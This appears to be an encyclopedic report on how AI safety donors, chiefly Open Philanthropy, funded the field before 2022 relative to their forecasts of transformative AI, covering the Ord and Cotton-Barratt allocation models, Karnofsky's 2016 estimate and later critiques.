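# AI safety funding before 2022 and the chance of transformative AI within twenty years

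## The funders, their forecasts and the charge of mismatch

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The field was tiny in 2015. That year Open Philanthropy, which later became its largest funder, published a first look at the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which put the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Over the next six years, a handful of donors supplied most of the charitable money for the field's growth. They had to choose what to pay for without knowing when the AI they worried about would arrive. From 2016, Open Philanthropy publicly gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years, though its staff thought the most likely dates were decades later than that. Critics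 have since asked whether the funding suited the early scenario at all, or only the later one.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its AI safety funding from 2015 and put its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion across all causes. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese (2023) counted about $336 million for AI safety, or about 12% of the organisation's giving, though that total includes grants made after 2021. The average AI safety grant was $1.67 million and the median was $257,000, so a few very large grants made up much of the total. Any judgement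 about how the money was divided therefore depends on how one classifies those few grants.

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, ran the first open grant competition for AI safety after Elon Musk pledged $10 million in January 2015. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of this money came from Musk, but Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because the $6 million he had set aside for the competition would have left promising proposals unfunded (Open Philanthropy, 2015, *Future of Life Institute grant*).

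Two smaller funds also supported AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals, and about half of its spending has gone to AI. It spent $1.4 million on all its causes in 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021, according to its *May 2021* (2021) report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. McAleese put its AI safety giving at about $53 million, again including later years.

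Adding these totals together would count some money twice, because some of the funders gave to one another. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. In 2021 the fund also received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). AI companies also paid for their own safety teams, but those were business decisions, and the complaint is about donors.

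The end of 2021 is a natural place to stop the count. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund, which by McAleese's estimate gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. Both FTX and the fund collapsed in November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Funding has grown a great deal since then. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 table of donors, lists Coefficient Giving alone at $400 million.

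### What the forecasts meant

Open Philanthropy's forecasts concerned "transformative AI", its own term. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgment, he added a longer one, which an AI system could meet in any of several ways. It could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. A system could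 meet this definition without being able to do everything a person can, so transformative AI could come before what people usually call artificial general intelligence.

Readers tended to picture something smaller, which Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far milder change. In his charts of six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is much larger than any effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Muehlhauser added that the full effects of transformative AI need not appear within the forecast period, as long as developments that more or less lock them in do. This matters for planning safety work because a technique that arrives after the lock-in may be too late, even if the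 economy still looks ordinary.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI of some stated level will arrive. The best ones give a probability for each date, but most people quote a single number. This is often the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, or the twenty-year probability, the chance of transformative AI within twenty years of the forecast. Karnofsky's 2016 figure of at least 10% was a twenty-year probability, covering the period to 2036. His median date was 2060. He confirmed this much later in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Karnofsky said that 2060 reflected his thinking in November 2021 and broadly for several years before. Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra reached a median of about 2050 in her 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimates the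 computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with brains, genomes and evolution.

It is easy to hear "10% by 2036" and "50% by 2060" as a hedge, or as two camps inside one organisation. They can simply be two points on the same curve. Take an invented forecaster who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by year 20 and a 50% chance of arriving by year 40. The probability then divides like this:

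| When transformative AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 10% |
| Between year 20 and year 40 | 40% |
| After year 40, or never | 50% |

The median date is year 40 and the twenty-year probability is 10%, and there is no tension between them.

A funder with this forecast should weigh both the probability of each scenario and its leverage, meaning how much good an extra unit of work does if that scenario comes true. The forecast gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years and a 40% chance of arriving between years 20 and 40, so the early scenario deserves the next dollar only if its leverage is more than four times as high. Suppose an extra million dollars of work does five times as much good if AI arrives early, perhaps because hardly anyone else will have prepared. The early scenario then scores 10 × 5 = 50, against 40 × 1 = 40 for the later one, and the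 funder should put the next million into the early scenario. With a leverage ratio of three, the scores are 30 and 40, and the money should go to the later scenario.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether to favor projects aimed at early AI. If AI comes early, few others will be working on the problem, which raises the value of each contribution, but the work will have little time to mature, which lowers it. A donor who thinks early arrival is close to hopeless may put that value near zero. A funder can also split the money between early and later scenarios, since the best early-scenario projects eventually run out and the next one is worse.

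So one has to look at a funder's grants to tell whether it neglected the early scenario or prepared for it. Neither a median date forty years away nor a public statement of the 10% is enough to tell.

### How long the money takes to work

Grants differ in their payoff delay, the time between paying for work and when it can first reduce risk. Suppose a one-year research project starts in January 2018 and tests a safety method on existing AI systems. If it succeeds, developers can use the result in 2019. A doctoral fellowship that starts on the same day has a longer delay, because a British doctorate typically takes four years and the student finishes around the start of 2022. The student may publish some useful papers along the way, but the donor is mainly paying to train a researcher, who will do most of their work after the degree.

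Under the invented forecast, a belief in possible early arrival does not rule out fellowships. If its 10% is spread evenly over the first twenty years, each year carries half a percentage point. The one-year project then comes too late for 0.5 of the 10 points and the fellowship for 2, so the trained researcher is still in time for 8. Work with a ten-year delay is in time for 5, and work with a twenty-year delay for none. An even spread probably understates the researcher's chance of being in time, because in most forecasts the chance per year rises over time, which puts more of the 10% late in the window. Someone who rejects fellowships because of short timelines must be thinking of something like five years, which is a much stronger claim than the one Open Philanthropy made.

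The window for the 2016 forecast ends in 2036 regardless of when a grant is made, so later grants do have less time to produce results. A four-year fellowship that began in 2016 left sixteen years for the graduate to be useful, and one that began in 2021 left eleven. An effort to build an academic field that needs fifteen years to produce results would have to start by 2021.

Quick-payoff work can help within about five years. The standard example is research on existing AI systems. Slow-payoff work, such as building a new academic field, brings its main benefit ten years or more after the grant. Many grants fall between the two or do some of both. A project's length is a poor guide to how long its benefits take to arrive. The projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition lasted one to three years, but Open Philanthropy tied their full benefits to "long-term field development"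 and did not expect to be able to judge their success with confidence.

### Three different complaints

People who say that the funding did not match the forecasts may mean that donors spent too little, that they funded the wrong mix of work, or that they promoted long timelines at the expense of short ones. Evidence that settles one of these complaints may not bear on the others, since a donor could spend generously on the wrong things, or spend well while telling everyone that AI was far away. All three also concern what the funders could have known at the time. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a median forecast of 2060 will have been too late, but a funder who held it may still have made good grants.

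The best support for the charge that too little was spent would be a list of good projects from before 2022 that went unfunded while donors had money available. Rejected applications are weaker evidence than they look. About seven in eight applicants to the 2015 competition got nothing, but Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of its reviewers had implied. The usual defence is that the field had little absorptive capacity, meaning the amount of money it can use well in a year given its people, projects and grant assessors. Few projects had the people and plan already in place for a donor to fund them with little investigation. Such evidence would answer much of the charge, but I doubt it could answer all of it, because capacity depends partly on earlier spending. A donor who found nothing to fund in 2020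 might have found more after paying to train people in 2016.

**The wrong mix was funded.** This complaint is about how the money was divided, whatever the total. It would gain support if most of the money before 2022 went to work that could do little by 2036, especially if donors turned down good quick-payoff proposals to pay for it. It would lose support if most of the money could have helped in an early scenario, or if documents from the time showed that grantmakers chose with that scenario in mind. Such documents deserve more weight than what staff remember now, since short timelines have become respectable in the years between. Some slow-payoff spending is not evidence of a mistake, because a forecaster who thinks later arrival is four times as likely as early arrival should usually prepare for it too.

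**Long timelines were promoted.** Yudkowsky has made this complaint most bluntly. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he charged that bad beliefs about timelines controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy and its allies promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook represented by Cotra's report and by a Joe Carlsmith report that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. Carlsmith's estimate concerns how dangerous the technology is once it exists, which is a separate dispute, and a funder could misjudge that danger and still be right about timelines.

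Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or a more pessimistic view of the risk had real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Tolerance of internal dissent would not count. Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagreed, but this does little to meet his standard. Readers in 2020 may still have taken a long report from the field's largest funder as the funder's position.

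The funder's defenders see the 10% forecast as a public warning that AI might come soon, from an organisation with a reputation to lose. Yudkowsky counts it as part of the damage, and compares it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers there is a 10% chance that it will go down within the week. Whether the expert did harm depends on what the passengers would have believed otherwise, as Yudkowsky accepted in the discussion under his post. The forecast would have slowed passengers who were already heading for the lifeboats, but if nearly all of them thought the ship was fine, it may have been the most alarming thing they had heard from anyone who looked authoritative.

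## 2014 and 2015: How to divide safety work between early and late AI

Before Open Philanthropy published its 10% forecast, two Oxford researchers wrote about how to prepare for AI that might come early but probably would not. Toby Ord thought most of the next decade's effort should go into building up people, money and influence, and direct research on specific dangers should come later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, argued that early AI might deserve more work than its low probability suggested, because so few people would get the chance to prepare for it.

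### Ord's case for building capacity first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project research group, Ord (2014) noted that work on threats to humanity's survival will stretch over decades, and that an hour of it can be worth far more in one year than in another. One effect that favours waiting is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that the danger lay in a different part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If they had started later, they could have picked a better target.

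Other effects favour acting early. Course setting means working out what a field should be doing. If a field is training the wrong specialists, less effort is wasted if people discover the mistake in year two than in year twenty. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill or organisation that need little upkeep. A university degree, for example, is useful for longer when earned at the start of a career than in the middle. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting for a young movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the movement had reached everyone who was easy to interest. He added that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

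The last effect is serial depth. Some research has to be done in stages, and extra people cannot start the third stage before someone has finished the second. Ord was least sure about this effect because the business examples he knew had lead times of a couple of years at most.

Money, influence and committed people can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter, so poor foresight does them little harm, but it can ruin a specific research project. Ord therefore wanted more work on capacity and direction over the next decade and more specific research in the decades after that. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that labour spent on building capacity or improving direction could produce ten times as much value.

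For a funder who takes early AI seriously, the weak point in Ord's argument is his estimate of when AI will arrive. He took it from a survey of 174 experts, whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. From this he concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, which he called a long time. But a median of 2040 leaves half the probability before 2040, and Ord offered no separate plan for that half. In July 2014 a commenter on the essay added that if AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20, then people working now will supply a much larger share of the total in the 10-year case.

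Ord did allow for some early research, which could show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the subject, or help with fundraising and recruitment. These are all ways of building capacity rather than attempts to have a solution ready in time. Another commenter thought a movement needed real research to form around, and that doing some would teach its members things they could not learn by planning. Because research can also build capacity, grants are hard to classify by title. A donor who paid for machine learning research in 2016 may have wanted the results, or may mainly have wanted to bring researchers into the field.

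### Cotton-Barratt's model

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of Ord's reasoning but thought uncertainty about when AI would arrive was another reason to do more direct work soon. He considered two scenarios. In the early one, S for "soon", people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years. In the later one, L, they first face it in 20 to 70 years. He left out later dates, and the chance that such AI never comes, because current work would matter less in those cases.

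The value of an extra unit of work on either problem, v, is the probability of facing the problem, p, times the chance that the extra unit solves it, m:

v(S) = p(S) × m(S)

v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

Estimating m was hard because nobody knew how difficult AI safety was, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose, using invented figures, that a solution could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, and that each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the true cost. Each tenfold increase in total spending then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, so the chance rises with the logarithm of spending. This means that an extra $1 million does about a tenth as much good when ten times as much is already being spent. It adds about 1.4 percentage points if the total would otherwise be $10 million, but only about 0.14 points if it would be $100 million.

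In general, if the chance of success is c × log(x) plus a constant, an extra unit adds about c/x, where x is all the work that people will do on the problem before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt wrote r(S) and r(L) for these totals. He added a factor n for nearsightedness, meaning how relevant work done today will be to the problem people eventually face. So m(S) is c × n(S)/r(S), and m(L) is c × n(L)/r(L). If c is the same for both problems it cancels, and dividing one value by the other gives:

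v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours the early scenario. The likelihood ratio p(S)/p(L) usually lowers the result, because most people think later arrival is more probable. The other two ratios together give the early scenario's leverage relative to the later one's. Today's researchers can see a near problem more clearly, and other people will have decades more to work on the later one. The more work others will do on the later problem, the stronger the case for working on the early one now.

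This first model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt did not believe that, so he built a second model on the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and the effort on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline. If a donor raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been in every later year. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the length of time left to grow drops out. What remains is how much it takes to add 1% today, which depends on the amount of work people have already done, h:

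v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Suppose people have put 300 researcher-years into the later problem and 100 into the early one. One more researcher-year adds 1% to the early problem's total and a third of a percent to the later problem's. This comparison still favors the early problem for having received less work so far, but it doesn't account for the decades of future work that the early problem will never receive.

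### The numbers, and how much they can bear

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The last two columns below, added for this report, show how much each result changes when one ratio varies from its lowest estimate to its highest and the others stay at their medians.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
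| Likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 2.6 to 25.5 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.6 | Not used |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.46 to 9.9 | Not used |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 | Not used | 0.22 to 2.2 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI is worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on later AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

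The survey is tiny. Three of the four ratios rest on five answers each, all from one institute, and the eight people who estimated the likelihood had discussed it first, so their answers are not independent. In the first model, the product of the estimates ranges from 0.12 using the lowest answers to 153 using the highest.

In the first model, only the ratio of total work, r(L)/r(S), can reverse the answer by itself. The model favors the early scenario as long as the later problem will get more than about three times as much work, and four of the five respondents thought it would get at least five times as much. With the other ratios at their medians, the next unit of work should go to early AI if it is at least a fifteenth as likely as later AI. Changing the twenty-year probability from 10% to 20% therefore doesn't change the decision, but the size of the safety field in 2050 could. In the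 second model, early AI has to be at least a third as likely, so both the forecast and the amount of past work can change the answer.

The ratio of total work, r, is also easy to get wrong. The value of an extra unit depends on the average of 1/r, which can be very different from one divided by the average r. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to attract 10 units of work or 1,000. The average is 505, but an extra unit is worth as much as if the problem were certain to attract about 20, because nearly all of its value comes from the case with only 10 units. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that respondents should estimate the ratio this way. Anyone who instead pictured a large future field and gave its expected size would have overrated work on early AI.

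He also warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work". If the value of an extra unit fell only with the square root of the total, a tenfold difference in total work would give the early scenario an advantage of about 3.2 instead of 10, and the first model's 3.3 would drop to 1.04, essentially a tie. The constant c might also differ between the problems if people are more unsure how hard one of them is. Cotton-Barratt thought this could hardly change the comparison by more than a factor of two, which is too little to overturn the first model's result but enough to overturn the second's.

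He concluded that work on neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good project for one will often beat a typical project for the other. He also concluded that work on later AI is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts. The models "weakly suggest" more focus on early AI, though that depends on giving a good deal of weight to the first model.

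### Karnofsky's forecast in the same model

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Neither he nor Cotton-Barratt put these figures into the model, so this calculation is new. Starting from 2016, the early scenario runs to 2036 and the later one to 2086. A straight line between Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 gives about 61% by 2086. The early scenario therefore gets 10% and the later one 51%, a ratio of about 0.2. The first model then gives roughly 3 and the second roughly 0.6. These results are almost the same as with the institute's median, so Open Philanthropy's leader was close to the Oxford researchers, at least on likelihood.

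The second of those results is sensitive to the starting year. If we start from 2021, when Karnofsky published the figures, the early scenario runs to 2041 and the later one from then to 2091. Straight lines between his dates now give about 18% and 45%, a ratio of 0.41, and the models give about 6.2 and 1.2, which both favour early AI. The results change because the twenty-year window ends five years later, when the same forecast gives a higher probability. His "more than 10%" is also a minimum, and a higher figure would raise them a little further. The results are also imprecise because transformative AI is not quite the same as Cotton-Barratt's human-level AI, and the remaining ratios are guesses from 2015.

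Someone with Karnofsky's forecast could not have used this model to justify ignoring early AI. The model does not support spending nearly everything on early AI either, because it estimates the value of the next unit of work, not of the whole budget. If funders tripled the total work on the early problem without adding work on the later one, the first model's 3 would fall to 1, and they would have no reason to keep favouring early AI.

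### What a donor could have bought

The model also doesn't specify what work on early AI would consist of. Cotton-Barratt thought the early scenario called for direct research, such as looking for ways to give an AI system the right values. It might also mean making assumptions about what kind of AI would arrive, so that researchers would solve at least some cases. People with more time might prefer a comprehensive approach. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum post that announced his paper, asked what such work looked like in practice. Cotton-Barratt mentioned studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI systems could learn them easily. He added that all of these might turn out to be useless and that a systematic review of the options would help. The reader suggested that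 the Future of Life Institute bear the early scenario in mind when giving out Elon Musk's money.

That exchange somewhat supports the funders' defenders, because in 2015 one of the people arguing for early-scenario work could name research directions but had no ready list of projects to fund. The exchange also shows that the argument was public and that at least one reader had already connected it to the field's first large sum of money.

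Cotton-Barratt saw a social reason why people might avoid such work. Suppose early AI has a 1% chance. In most of the other 99% of cases, people looking back will think the chance was practically zero and that anyone who spent twenty years preparing for it wasted their time. Few people want to risk their careers that way. He also saw that people like close, concrete problems, which could draw them to this work, but he thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger. Grantmakers face the same fear, since most grants aimed at an unlikely scenario will look mistaken afterwards even if they were good bets.

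### Whether money works as fast as people

Cotton-Barratt allowed work on a problem to be measured in either dollars or researcher-years. The difference matters to a donor, because money has no effect until there are people to do the work it funds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the two separately. It compares scenarios in which AI systems take over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage in the 2027 scenario, while funders probably have the most in a scenario closer to the 2035 one.

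If transformative AI were two years away, the field would be short of people more than money, and donors could not train researchers or build organisations in time to use tens of billions of dollars. Longer timelines would also let resources compound. Forethought estimated that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, had grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2.6 to 9.3 over ten years. But governments and other donors would also have had ten years to take notice, which would leave less for the community to add.

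The note also argues that what a donor gains by preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. That future may still go badly, for example because a few people seize control. The note's two authors each estimated how good it would be in each scenario. One rated the 2035 future about 29% better than the 2027 one, and the other about 54% better, so preparing for 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk by that much more to be worth as much. They had little confidence in these figures and thought they could easily have ranked the scenarios the other way on another day. The estimates also depend on conditions in 2026, such as how soon China might overtake the United States in AI, so they are of little use for judging grants made ten years earlier.

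The argument about money and people applies to those grants, but it supports the funders less than it first appears to. All three of Forethought's scenarios fall within twenty years of 2026. Even its "long" scenario would count as AI soon in Cotton-Barratt's model, and Forethought advises funders to aim about nine years ahead. In 2016, the same advice would have meant worrying less about AI in 2018 and more about AI in the mid-2020s, well within the twenty years in which Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI.

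A shortage of people could still justify a discount on early-scenario grants. Suppose all of a dollar for later AI produces useful work, but only part of a dollar for early AI does so in time. If that part is about 30 cents, the first model's result falls from 3.3 to 1. A donor in 2016 who expected to lose more than 70% of early-scenario money because there were too few people had a reason to put the next dollar into the later scenario, even under the model that most favours early AI. But that donor could also have paid to train people, who would have been ready long before 2036.

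### Spreading work across dates

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026), twelve years after his first essay, when the expected dates for transformative AI were much closer. His median was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years ahead. He advised hedging by giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, since it would arrive when the world was least prepared. He thought governments and academics hedged too little, while people already working on AI risk hedged strongly, perhaps too strongly, and probably underrated work that takes five years or more to produce results.

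Ord gave the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have real influence. He put the chance that transformative AI would come first at 1 in 5, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The loss would have been even smaller under Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast, so the better argument for early-scenario work at the time was that so few people were doing it. Ord accepted that the shortage of people can matter more than the risk of the work coming too late.

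Ord also gave an example of slow work that paid off. When he first met Allan Dafoe, around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners, and many governments wanted their help. So a new field can become useful within about ten years, soon enough for much of the twenty-year window. But this is only one case, and Ord picked it because it succeeded, whereas failed attempts to start a field are harder to remember.

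Some people think the community did too little of this kind of building. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reopened the discussion under Ord's 2014 essay, asking whether the past decade's resources had gone to the right things or whether more should have gone into increasing funding, influence and the size of the community. One respondent was confident that the community should have invested more in growth at the expense of research, because it still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. Only a handful of people replied, so the thread is weak evidence of general opinion, but this respondent's view is the opposite of the complaint that funders spent too much on the long run.

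In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney leaned slightly towards early AI and suggested planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. One of his reasons was that people who prepare for early AI can change plans if it does not come, while people who prepare for late AI may have no time to change. He granted that some slow work, such as building a community, cannot be rushed at the end. A straight line between Karnofsky's 2021 figures for 2036 and 2060 puts the 30th percentile at about 2048. Karnofsky would therefore have planned mainly for a date about twelve years after the end of the twenty-year window, even under a rule that favours early AI.

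How much weight early AI deserves also depends on how dangerous one expects AI to be. As Delaney noted, someone who thinks things will probably go well should expect much of the remaining danger to come from unusually early AI, while someone who expects disaster almost regardless has reason to focus on later dates, when success is more likely. This reasoning counts against both sides of the dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs. It implies that a grantmaker who accepted Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for the risk of catastrophe had more reason to prepare for early AI than a pessimist like Eliezer Yudkowsky did.

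Slow research may also help if transformative AI arrives early, before the research is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research programme to capable AI systems, which would then need to rely less on their own judgement about what to study. That only works if those systems are trustworthy enough to do safety research, and it would have been a very speculative reason to make a grant in 2016.

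In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that people should respond to this uncertainty by specialising, with different people preparing for different dates, and that it is a mistake for everyone to make the same bet. A small donor can follow this advice by picking one scenario and leaving the others to someone else. Open Philanthropy supplied so much of the field's money that there was little reason to expect other donors to cover a scenario it left out, so it had to spread its own grants across the dates.

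## 2016: A ten per cent chance within twenty years, and the plan built on it

On 6 May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published two posts on its blog. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined transformative AI and gave his forecast for it. *The Philanthropic Opportunity* explained why AI risk should be a major priority that year and what kinds of grant he hoped to make. Open Philanthropy had given little to the field by then, so the posts show how he reasoned from forecast to plan before he had many grants to defend.

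### The estimate

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10% or higher, and highly confident it would put the chance at 1% or higher. Neither post gives a median date, so a reader in 2016 could not tell how much of the remaining probability he put in the 2040s and how much in the next century.

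Karnofsky also had to answer an objection he had once raised himself. "Pascal's mugging" describes arguments in which the stakes are so vast that even a minuscule chance of success seems to justify the cost. He had rejected such arguments for AI safety, and he still thought that being unable to prove a probability tiny was no reason to call it fairly high. But he felt able to tell probabilities apart in the range around 10%. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, unless AI made it possible.

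Karnofsky found little help in existing forecasts. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the expert surveys and found only one that avoided the worst problems in selecting respondents, a 2014 survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. It asked when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and the mean answers were 2034 and 2072. By either measure, the 10% date fell within Karnofsky's twenty years and the 50% date fell well outside. Karnofsky still distrusted the survey because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. The dates could be too early if those who engaged with the question were unusually excited about AI, or too late if they had overlooked the money and researchers then flowing into the field.

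Trends in computing were no better. People had tried to work out when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. By one method they already did, for about $3 an hour. A second method gave a date between 2027 and 2055 for when such a machine could compete with a person earning $100 an hour. Muehlhauser gave these forecasts very little weight, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. His own 70% interval for AI that could do most human jobs ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called it unstable. He also predicted with confidence that such AI would not arrive within ten years, so he presumably put most of the remaining 30% beyond 120 years, since an even split would put 15% inside the first ten.

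Karnofsky relied much more on long conversations with three friends who worked in machine learning: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy listed Amodei and Olah as working at Google Brain and Steinhardt as a doctoral student at Stanford. They were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. The list was not clearly long, and several of the problems might share a solution. Transformative AI would have looked far away if the list had been long and varied, with a separate breakthrough needed for each item.

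Further work on deep learning, the method behind a recent large improvement in image recognition, might also solve some of them. In a standard test, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Karnofsky thought it possible that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI. Three other early-career researchers joined the work on the list, and he judged that the combined views of all six suggested a chance of 10% or more.

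This is thin evidence for a ten per cent estimate. Half of the six advisers were Karnofsky's friends, all were early in their careers, and he allowed that they might have missed many problems. The list was still private, and he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. To look for disagreement, he asked 35 AI researchers outside his circle to discuss his views and plans, and 25 agreed. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent researchers he suspected were sceptics declined to talk. He also thought there was a substantial chance that he would have believed the over-optimistic AI forecasts of the field's early decades. In the estimate's favour, he could name findings that would have lowered it, such as a longer list or lower odds from his advisers. For judging the grants, the quality of the evidence matters less than the fact that Karnofsky believed the estimate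 and said Open Philanthropy should act on it.

### How the estimate raised the cause's rank

Karnofsky said that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it so highly. He reasoned that the stakes more than made up for a 10% chance of mattering within twenty years. He had also compared AI with other potentially transformative developments, such as very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing, and thought that few of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the same period. AI also stood out because recent progress was fast, there was a plausible route from that progress to transformation, and nobody could name a clear obstacle.

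Ranking AI highly mostly meant giving it staff time. A week earlier, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky had announced that Daniel Dewey would work on AI full-time. Karnofsky himself and his colleague Nick Beckstead would also spend a significant part of their time on it, which would leave them less time to search for other causes. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he set no target for AI. He considered senior staff time scarcer than money, so devoting it to AI was a real commitment. But he could keep that commitment while making few grants, and he warned that Open Philanthropy might not give large amounts in the area for a long time.

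The forecast was only one reason for the high rank. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an Open Philanthropy memo written later that year, Karnofsky traced his change of view to the reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. When they did neither, he concluded that they had no strong hidden arguments against worrying about AI, and by early 2015 he thought the danger was real. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come. That August, Open Philanthropy still said only that AI able to do many or all human mental tasks might plausibly arrive "some time this century".

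### Why twenty years counted as urgent

Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's post on grants the same day as the forecast. In it, he called a twenty-year window "urgent" from a philanthropist's perspective, because charitable money often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it supports the gradual growth of organisations and fields. In a 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said results usually take between five and twenty years.

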